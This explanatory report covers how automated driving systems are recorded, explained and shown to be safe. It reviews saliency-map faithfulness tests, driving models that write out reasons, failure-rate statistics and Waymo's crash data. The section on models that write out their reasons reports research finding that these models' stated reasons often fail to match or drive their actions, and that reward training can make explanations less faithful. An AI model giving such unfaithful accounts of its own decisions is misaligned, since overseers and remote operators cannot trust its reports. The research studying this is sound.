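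According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is on the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display must show when automated driving was switched on or off, although data protection rules can restrict access to the exact times. National law largely determines whether an insurer, a police officer or an injured passenger has a right to the full recording.

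These requirements are not yet in force under the UN agreement that lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of July 30, 2026.

### Why a record is not an explanation

For the imaginary taxi, a good record might show that the network reported a pedestrian, the planner requested an emergency stop and the brakes acted 0.2 seconds later. This would explain why the car braked, but not why the network labelled a bag as a pedestrian.

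Engineers can look for the cause of the mistake by running the recorded images through the same version of the software and changing one thing at a time. If the label disappears when they dull the bag's surface in the images, the reflection probably contributed to the mistake. They need the original software and images good enough to reproduce the error, because compressing an image to save storage may change the network's answer.

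Even detailed data may not lead to a cause, and investigators never found what triggered the fault on Qantas Flight 72.

End-to-end driving widens the gap. A single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path, and it may not produce separate labels and predictions along the way. The Uber car's log was informative because its software had distinct stages. With an end-to-end network, a recorder might store only the images and the steering command, with no intermediate step that a person could read. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies that Japan consulted discussed "explainability and root cause analysis" as one of five regulatory topics for such systems.

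Recording more data helps only if someone has decided what the data should show. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)*, an industry guide, lists 39 data elements intended to show what the system detected, what it did and which technical factors contributed to an event.

### Two standards for explanations

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate levels of transparency for each group that needs information: users, the general public, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels run from 0 (none) to 5 and are written so that an assessor can check whether a system meets them.

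For users, a manual that describes how the system works and gives examples of its behaviour can meet Level 1. At Level 3, a user can request a short explanation of what the system has just done. The taxi passenger, for example, could ask why the car had braked. At Level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a different situation, such as whether the car would brake for a cardboard box.

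ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, focuses on methods for explaining machine learning models and other AI systems. It relates these methods to the aims of different groups and to the stages of a system's life.

A developer could use IEEE 7001 to choose a transparency target for each group and TS 6254 to find a method for reaching it. But neither sets the level of transparency a driverless car needs before it can carry passengers. A high level also does not show that a car drives safely, because a system can clearly explain frequent mistakes.

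### Should approval depend on explanation?

EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. Others would judge a system mainly by its performance. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) describes the UN driving rules as performance-based, with approval resting on a safety case. The AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle administrators, also supports a focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. Performance-based rules can still require evidence for investigators, as the UN rules do with the data recorder.

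Supporters of the performance view often point to medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not discover how it relieves pain until the 1970s. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation, because doctors themselves often don't fully understand why treatments work.

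Requiring explanations could also make a system less safe. Suppose an opaque detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and an explainable one misses two. Requiring the explainable detector would double the misses, and its explanations would have to help engineers eliminate at least half of them for it to be as safe as the opaque one. An explainable model sometimes performs just as well, so a regulator would need to check whether this trade-off exists.

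The comparison with medicines has limits. Every aspirin tablet contains the same active ingredient that researchers tested, but an overnight update can change how a whole fleet behaves. A clinical trial can compare similar patients with and without a drug, but a driverless fleet operates on routes and in weather that its company selects, so it is harder to compare fairly with human drivers. If a dangerous situation is rare, the company may also have little data on how the fleet handles it before someone gets hurt.

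Waymo's trouble with school buses supports parts of both positions. The engineers learned what to change from an explanation, but the regulator needed later performance data to see that the change was not enough.

An approval authority could therefore reasonably require that the company can investigate failures, rather than that the system can explain every decision as it makes it. Explanations during operation matter most when a person, such as a pilot or remote worker, has to act on them. Before release, the authority could test the company's ability to investigate by choosing several failures from the company's trials, asking its engineers to find the causes, and checking in new trials whether their changes prevent similar failures.

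## Do explanations match what the system actually did?

The imaginary taxi's record shows that its network labelled a bin bag as a pedestrian. To find out why, engineers need a method that connects the label to something in the image. Different methods can give different answers for the same image, so engineers must also check each answer against the network's behaviour.

### How engineers produce an explanation

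A gradient map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map of how much the pedestrian score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the score were 3a + b, the gradient would be 3 for pixel a and 1 for pixel b. For a real network, software calculates the gradients by working backwards from the score through every layer. A popular variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative values at each step, which makes the map cleaner. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. This helps when the score has levelled off and tiny changes to the pixels no longer affect it.

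Shapley values come from game theory and divide the score among features. In this example, the network's pedestrian score depends on whether the bag has an upright shape and a shiny surface:

| Upright shape | Shiny surface | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Adding the shape first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after the shine raises the score by 0.7. The Shapley value of the shape is the average, 0.55. The shine adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this property completeness.

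These values are easy to misread. Dulling the upright bag lowers its score by 0.4, though an engineer might expect a drop of 0.25. The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to about a million for 20. For images, engineers usually group pixels into patches and test only a sample of the combinations.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision. If the car brakes at scores above 0.6, either dulling the bag or laying it flat would have prevented the stop. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network, at least for inputs similar to the one being explained. To build one, engineers run many altered versions of the image through the network and look for a rule that reproduces most of the outputs, such as "upright and shiny means pedestrian".

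Models such as the geometric lidar detector in Perception Simplex need no separate explanation because people can follow their calculations. By contrast, some recent driving models generate a sentence about the scene and their intended action before they produce a path.

### Faithful or only plausible

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person.

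The network may have reacted to the bag's reflection on the wet road even if the heat map highlights the bag. The map looks plausible because a person would also look at the bag. Engineers who trusted it might add hundreds of pictures of bags on dry roads to the training data and find that the car still brakes.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. If its map looks like one from a network trained on the correct labels, the map does not reflect the connection between images and labels.

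When the network's weights were randomised, plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, many values changed sign, but the shape of a bird remained visible. Someone judging by eye could have accepted a map from a randomised network.

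*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later disputed what it means to fail the test. Some of the images contained only one digit, so even an untrained network's map might highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld created images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before, because it highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

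Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise passes the test with an excellent score, because it looks different every time. They also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's answer, and by this measure guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. Some similarity after scrambling is correct. If the untouched early layers do not react to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling.

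The principle behind the 2018 test still holds, because a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain it. The test can reveal that a method is suspect, but passing is weak evidence that a method is sound, and the scores should not be used to rank methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both kinds of scrambling to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses than the classifiers in the original test.

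### Deleting what the explanation highlights

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the score falls. The insertion test instead adds the same pixels to an empty image and measures how quickly the score rises.

Software can't delete a pixel without putting something in its place, which complicates the deletion test. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 explanation methods with over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed depending on whether they replaced pixels with noise, a single colour or a scrambled piece of the same image.

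They proved that this happens even in a model that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For example, one pixel might have a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3, and another a value of 0.8 and a weight of 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 0.3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.8, so the second seems more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the score three times as much for the first, so the first seems more important. The two replacements therefore favour different explanation methods, even though the model is completely understood.

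The insertion test produced steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. A network's reaction to a few pixels on a blank background may reveal little about how it handles a street scene. Researchers still use these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies them to 1,000 images and uses two kinds of replacement because the results are sensitive to such settings.

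Two reasonable measures of which part of an image matters most can disagree, even when both fill in hidden parts the same way. For example, a detector might give a woman in a reflective jacket a pedestrian score of 0.9. Her head or her legs alone would score 0.7, and the jacket alone would score 0.3. Adding the jacket to her head, her legs or both raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9. Her head therefore ranks above the jacket when each part is scored alone. The jacket ranks higher when parts are judged by how much the score drops without them, because hiding the jacket lowers the score to 0.7, while hiding her head leaves it at 0.9.

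- Sufficiency measures how much the score drops if only the named feature remains. It drops by 0.2 for the head and 0.6 for the jacket, so the head is the better explanation.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops if the named feature disappears. It doesn't drop at all without the head, because the legs are still there, but it drops by 0.2 without the jacket. The jacket is therefore the better explanation.

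Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures and a third can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. They argue that the choice of measure has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. An engineer deciding what to change would care more about what happens when a feature disappears, while one checking whether the detector can cope when a person is partly hidden would care more about which parts are enough for a detection.

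Engineers can also avoid some artificial images by changing the real scene. For example, they can put a dull bag and then a shiny one on the same wet test track and see which one makes the car brake.

### What stress does to a heat map

When noise or fog changes the input slightly, the explanation can change far more than the decision. Many image networks keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. If the two largest values are 1.00 from the top of a bag and 0.99 from its side, the gradient map highlights only the top. If noise then raises the second value to 1.01, the output rises by only 0.01, but the map switches to highlighting only the side.

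An attacker can exploit this sensitivity. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images too slightly for people to notice. The network gave the same labels, but the explanations changed dramatically. Because the researchers chose the alterations deliberately, their results do not show how often ordinary rain or camera noise would have the same effect.

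One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. The averaged map is steadier, but it describes the network's average behaviour across the noisy copies instead of its response to the exact image the car recorded. Each copy also requires its own pass through the network, which is easier to do in an investigation than in a moving car.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, though. Suppose a car combines camera and lidar data to give a pedestrian a score of 0.9, and the lidar then fails. If the camera alone gives a score of 0.7, the car still brakes, but a faithful explanation has to change because the lidar no longer contributes. An explanation that never changed would pass any stability test without showing how the network reached its decision. A useful stress test therefore has to measure both how much the explanation changes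 and how much the network's use of its inputs changes.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short written explanation, and then produces a path for the next few seconds. A typical explanation is that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers. The team trained the model on 700,000 video segments paired with reasons (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). Human annotators could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before a decision, so that no reason could depend on later events.

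To measure agreement, software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the action described in the text. The score is 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 otherwise. A small version of the model, with half a billion learned weights, averaged 0.62 at first.

The team then rewarded the model for giving better reasons, as graded by another AI model. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53, so the explanations became a worse guide to what the car would do. When the team also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85 and the grade stayed at 4.5, though about one explanation in seven still did not match the car's path.

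Even perfect agreement between the text and the path would not prove that the text caused the path. A passenger who says "red light" whenever the driver brakes always agrees with the driver but never causes the car to stop. Something similar could happen in Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that computes the path uses the model's internal data on the images and the car's motion as well as the text. A red light could therefore affect the text and the path separately.

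In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's written reasoning and action will be consistent if each step of the reasoning determines the next and the last step determines the action. But they can also be consistent when the model computes its action by another route, so consistency alone doesn't show that the reasoning determined the action. Rewarding consistency may even teach a model to describe its path accurately instead of following its stated reason.

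Written reasons can still be useful even if they don't match what the system actually did. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained without written reasons. Generating the reasons took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each decision. A car at 45 mph travels 1.4 metres in those 70 milliseconds.

### Changing the stated reason

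Changing only a model's reasoning text shows whether that text affects its driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the text, negated it or rewrote the decision in it (for example, from moving left to moving right), then measured how far the path shifted on average.

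A model might react to any new wording, so the researchers subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the shifts in metres. ORION was tested on different scenes from the others.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
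| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needed some text where its explanation usually appears, but the meaning of that text mattered less. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model with additional training, responded to the meaning most consistently. Yet deleting its explanation had almost no effect, so the model could produce much the same path without a stated reason.

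Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. Their conclusion fits ORION and AutoVLA better than Alpamayo-1.5. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane, and blanking the cameras is an extreme change to compare this with.

A small reaction can also be desirable. If someone inserts the words "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should still brake based on its camera input. But if the car can safely ignore its text, that text can't be cited as the cause of its actions.

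The same study checked whether the direction in each model's original text matched the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's text and path matched in 187 of 202 cases (93%) on one dataset, although its path barely depended on what the text said. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 (46%), despite evidence that its text affected its path. Alpamayo-R1's matched in 59 of 121 (49%).

The Alpamayo figures may be too low because these models often describe a small movement around an obstacle, after which the car may return to its lane or follow a bend in the other direction. The figures also can't be compared directly with the earlier score of 0.85, which came from a smaller model and different scoring rules. The Alpamayo-R1 tested here had not received the extra training that rewarded agreement between explanations and actions.

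Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change when they replaced its reasons with contradictory ones. They tested this on only one scene, so the results from Manalu and colleagues, who used 349 driving events, are stronger evidence.

In the main test, 13 models had to identify which things in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light matters now, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if she stepped out, and a parked car may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Across the models, the share of correct answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the predicted path (r = −0.1), so a regulator who tested only a model's answers would learn little about how well it drives.

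### Written reasons in unusual scenes

Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. None of the new texts cited the missing object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on the images. But the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described moving right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, it described moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

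Foutter and colleagues added fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 of the scenes to make them harder. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate in only 4.6%. When a cyclist appeared, the text described the car as yielding, but the path had the car steer without slowing down. A remote worker who read that text would have expected the car to brake.

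They also trained their own model with a reward for consistent reasoning. It responded properly in both text and path in about five of the 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are too small to show that the training helped. The scenes contained AI-generated imagery that none of the models had encountered in training, and the same AI model that added the hazards judged the responses. The low scores are therefore a warning sign, but they cannot be used to estimate how these models would handle a real cyclist.

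### Do explanations help people decide?

A faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Hearing only the action led to poor driving. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

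More information can also make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse than the others at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

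Whether an explanation reduces misplaced trust seems to depend on how much work it saves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the answer easy to check. Explanations helped little when checking took as much effort as solving the maze.

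A remote worker with a few seconds to act may therefore find a close-up of the supposed pedestrian more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because she can check the image at a glance. Neither the apartment study nor the maze study put people in an emergency, and the drivers in the simulator heard true reasons. A company should test its own displays under realistic time limits, and the tests should include explanations that are fluent but wrong.

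### Would simpler models solve the problem?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not have to rely on a separate explanation of a model. She points out that such an explanation can never match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody knows whether the case at hand is one of them.

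She also gives an example of how little a heat map may explain. A network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" both highlighted the dog's face. They showed which part of the image the network used, but not how it used that part.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest when the data's features already have a meaning, such as a person's age or a chip's temperature. She argues that simple models often perform as well as opaque ones on such data. Ranjbar and colleagues likewise call for interpretable models to manage the reliability of vehicle electronics.

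Camera images are harder to explain because a single pixel's brightness means nothing by itself. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. For example, it might identify a bird because the head resembles one in a training image. Such networks have been nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on bird photographs.

But the network makes the comparison using features it has learned, so two parts it treats as similar may not look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed that ordinary image compression could lead to comparisons that made no sense, and a car's cameras face worse disturbances than compression.

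*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead presents an image classifier that produces its own map of the patches it used. The maps changed when the team scrambled the network's weights, but given the work of Binder and colleagues, this is only modest evidence that the maps match what the network did. Labelling a photograph is also much easier than tracking several people through rain.

Lidar is a partial exception because the geometric detector in Perception Simplex works directly on lidar points, without a learned model. But this simplicity meant the car usually stopped for harmless obstacles beside its lane.

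Rudin's advice is therefore practical for much of a driving system, even if no interpretable model can yet replace the perception network. Engineers can use readable rules for emergency braking and independent safety checks, and can keep perception, prediction and planning as separate stages with recorded outputs. The Tempe investigators could identify the rule that erased the woman's track because it was ordinary software that a person could read.

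## How much operating experience would demonstrate safety, and what does the record show?

Companies have to use operating experience to estimate how often a whole system will fail in traffic, and the rarer the failure, the more experience they need. An engineer can find a mistake in a braking rule by reading the software, but can't determine the system's failure rate that way.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

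Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any given hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. To show that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would probably not have survived it. For a confidence level C, its chance of surviving can be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives

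n = −ln(1 − C)/p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average time between failures at rate p. For a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is also the figure for the ASIL D hardware target, the test must last about 300 million hours. The hypothetical fleet of 5,000 robotaxis would need 12 years to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also rejected estimating reliability by multiplying the failure rates of several versions of a program, because testing cannot show that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If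 a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

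A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing the test without one.

### Using what is already known

The formula leaves out everything an assessor knew before the test, such as how carefully the company built the system and how the system performed in earlier trials. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. But few people could defend a complete prior for a new driving system.

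Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than t". Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the solution for several cases. For n miles without a failure, it is approximately

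confidence = a·e^(−tn) / [a·e^(−tn) + (1 − a)·e^(−bn)]

Here a is the prior confidence that the rate is at or below t, and b is the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The worst prior puts probability a at t, the highest rate that meets the target, and the remaining 1 − a just above b, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. A failure-free record distinguishes these two rates less well than any other pair the assessor's statement allows.

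An assessor who is already 90% sure that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is below the human rate, instead of the 275 million required by the simple formula. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 300 million. The reduction therefore depends on the initial 90% confidence, which the assessor has to justify with evidence such as independent tests or experience with similar systems.

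### What the log leaves out

Salako and Muhammad also studied what happens when operating records lack detail. Their example is a runtime monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene and can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind.

This makes no difference until the monitor fails. In one calculation, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes 900 billion correct decisions and fails once. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs about ten billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. One who does know, and who has evidence that even a good monitor will occasionally fail in each way, needs about ten trillion. With each car making ten decisions a second, the imaginary robotaxi fleet would take four days to make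 ten billion decisions and 11 years to make ten trillion.

The difference arises because a good monitor might fail mostly in one way and hardly ever in the other. If the log records only "failure", the assessor can attribute it to the more common type. A recorded "missed danger" is much stronger evidence that the monitor is bad if misses were supposed to be extremely rare. An assessor who cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses would lose all confidence after one miss, and no number of later successes would restore it.

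So an assessor can use a cautious method and still be too optimistic, because the caution applies only to the information the assessor puts in. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of false alarms and misses that could have produced the total, and using the least favourable result.

Recording the type can be hard because, if the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation, and Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in that reconstruction. Their failure rates are illustrative, and they offer no way to convert decisions into injuries per mile.

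They test the assumption that decisions are independent. If an assessor doubts this assumption, their confidence rises with each success at first but eventually falls, because a very long run of successes could simply mean the car has stayed in easy conditions.

### Smaller crashes and simulated ones

Counting less severe crashes also reduces the miles needed. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash that causes serious injury or death about once every five million miles, according to Waymo. At that rate, a failure-free test would take 14 million miles. Human drivers have crashes that deploy an airbag about eight times as often, so a failure-free test based on those would take under two million miles. Real fleets will have some of these crashes, so researchers usually compare the fleet's total with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

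This comparison is evidence about deaths only if a fleet that prevents minor crashes also prevents fatal ones. That is plausible when both kinds of crash have the same cause, such as a driver looking away. It would not hold for a system that avoids most minor crashes but, once in several hundred million miles, fails to detect a stationary lorry while travelling at full speed.

Simulation can concentrate on the situations that matter. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of a car once in 10,000 miles. If the car handles 300,000 simulated cases without a failure, the formula gives 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than one in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such failure in a billion miles. Showing the same on the road would take three billion failure-free miles. But if pedestrians step out every 1,000 miles, the true rate could be ten times higher. The simulation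 also has to reproduce the glare, clutter and late reactions that cause real failures, and the estimate doesn't cover scenarios nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the test used only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

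Even in simulation, the worst cases may be too rare to turn up by chance. Importance sampling deliberately makes them more common and then corrects for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ f(x)/g(x)

N is the number of runs, and the sum covers only those that end in failure. For each failed run, f(x) is how likely the scenario is on the road and g(x) is how likely it was in the test. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out with less than a second's warning, but engineers include that situation in half of their 10,000 test runs. Each failure in those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car fails in 50 of them, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, a million runs would produce one failure on average.

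The method assumes that engineers know how often the difficult case occurs, though they may have observed it only a few times. It also works poorly if the failures occur in cases they did not oversample, since oversampling sudden pedestrians reveals little about reversing lorries. Salako and Muhammad cite work arguing that scenario testing in general needs better rules for when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk and how faithful a simulator has to be.

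### Why an update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their driving software. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Those miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault, which appeared only with the software released on August 20, according to the recall report NHTSA published.

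Testing every version from scratch would take too long. Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 3.5 to 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so a single version would have to stay unchanged, without even fixes, for almost a year and a half to reach 275 million miles.

A company can count some evidence from an old version of its software toward a new one if it can argue that the new version is at least as safe. This is often reasonable, since most updates change only part of the software and engineers rerun earlier tests. But the argument can go wrong, as it did with the August update, when a change to prediction altered what another feature did. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant updates and point to extensions of the method that allow for change. One such approach releases software to a few vehicles first, then to more as evidence builds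 up. However, a few vehicles may take months to encounter a rare problem.

Waymo pools all versions of its system when it publishes crash rates. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a fair way to measure the whole programme's effect on road safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the safety of the latest version.

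### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
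|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals only in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts its figures imply (about 3, 80 and 183), assuming the human rates are exact. The top row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

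Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from the smaller group, so it matters less than it seems that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. Waymo demonstrated this with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles. Once the human group had driven more than 100 million miles, adding more human miles hardly changed the uncertainty interval.

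The reductions vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. These include cases where someone else hit the robotaxi from behind, which its own driving can only partly prevent. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

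### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo produces these figures itself, using methods its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. It takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage and much of the detail about each crash.

The human rates involve more judgement. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Location matters a great deal because the estimated human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of these crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It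 makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those human rates may be too low.

The crash rate also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes would therefore make the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

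Waymo's September 2026 announcement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury goes a little beyond the data. The figure is Waymo's best estimate of how many injury crashes it prevented, assuming that each would have injured at least one person. It is not a minimum, because it would drop to about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

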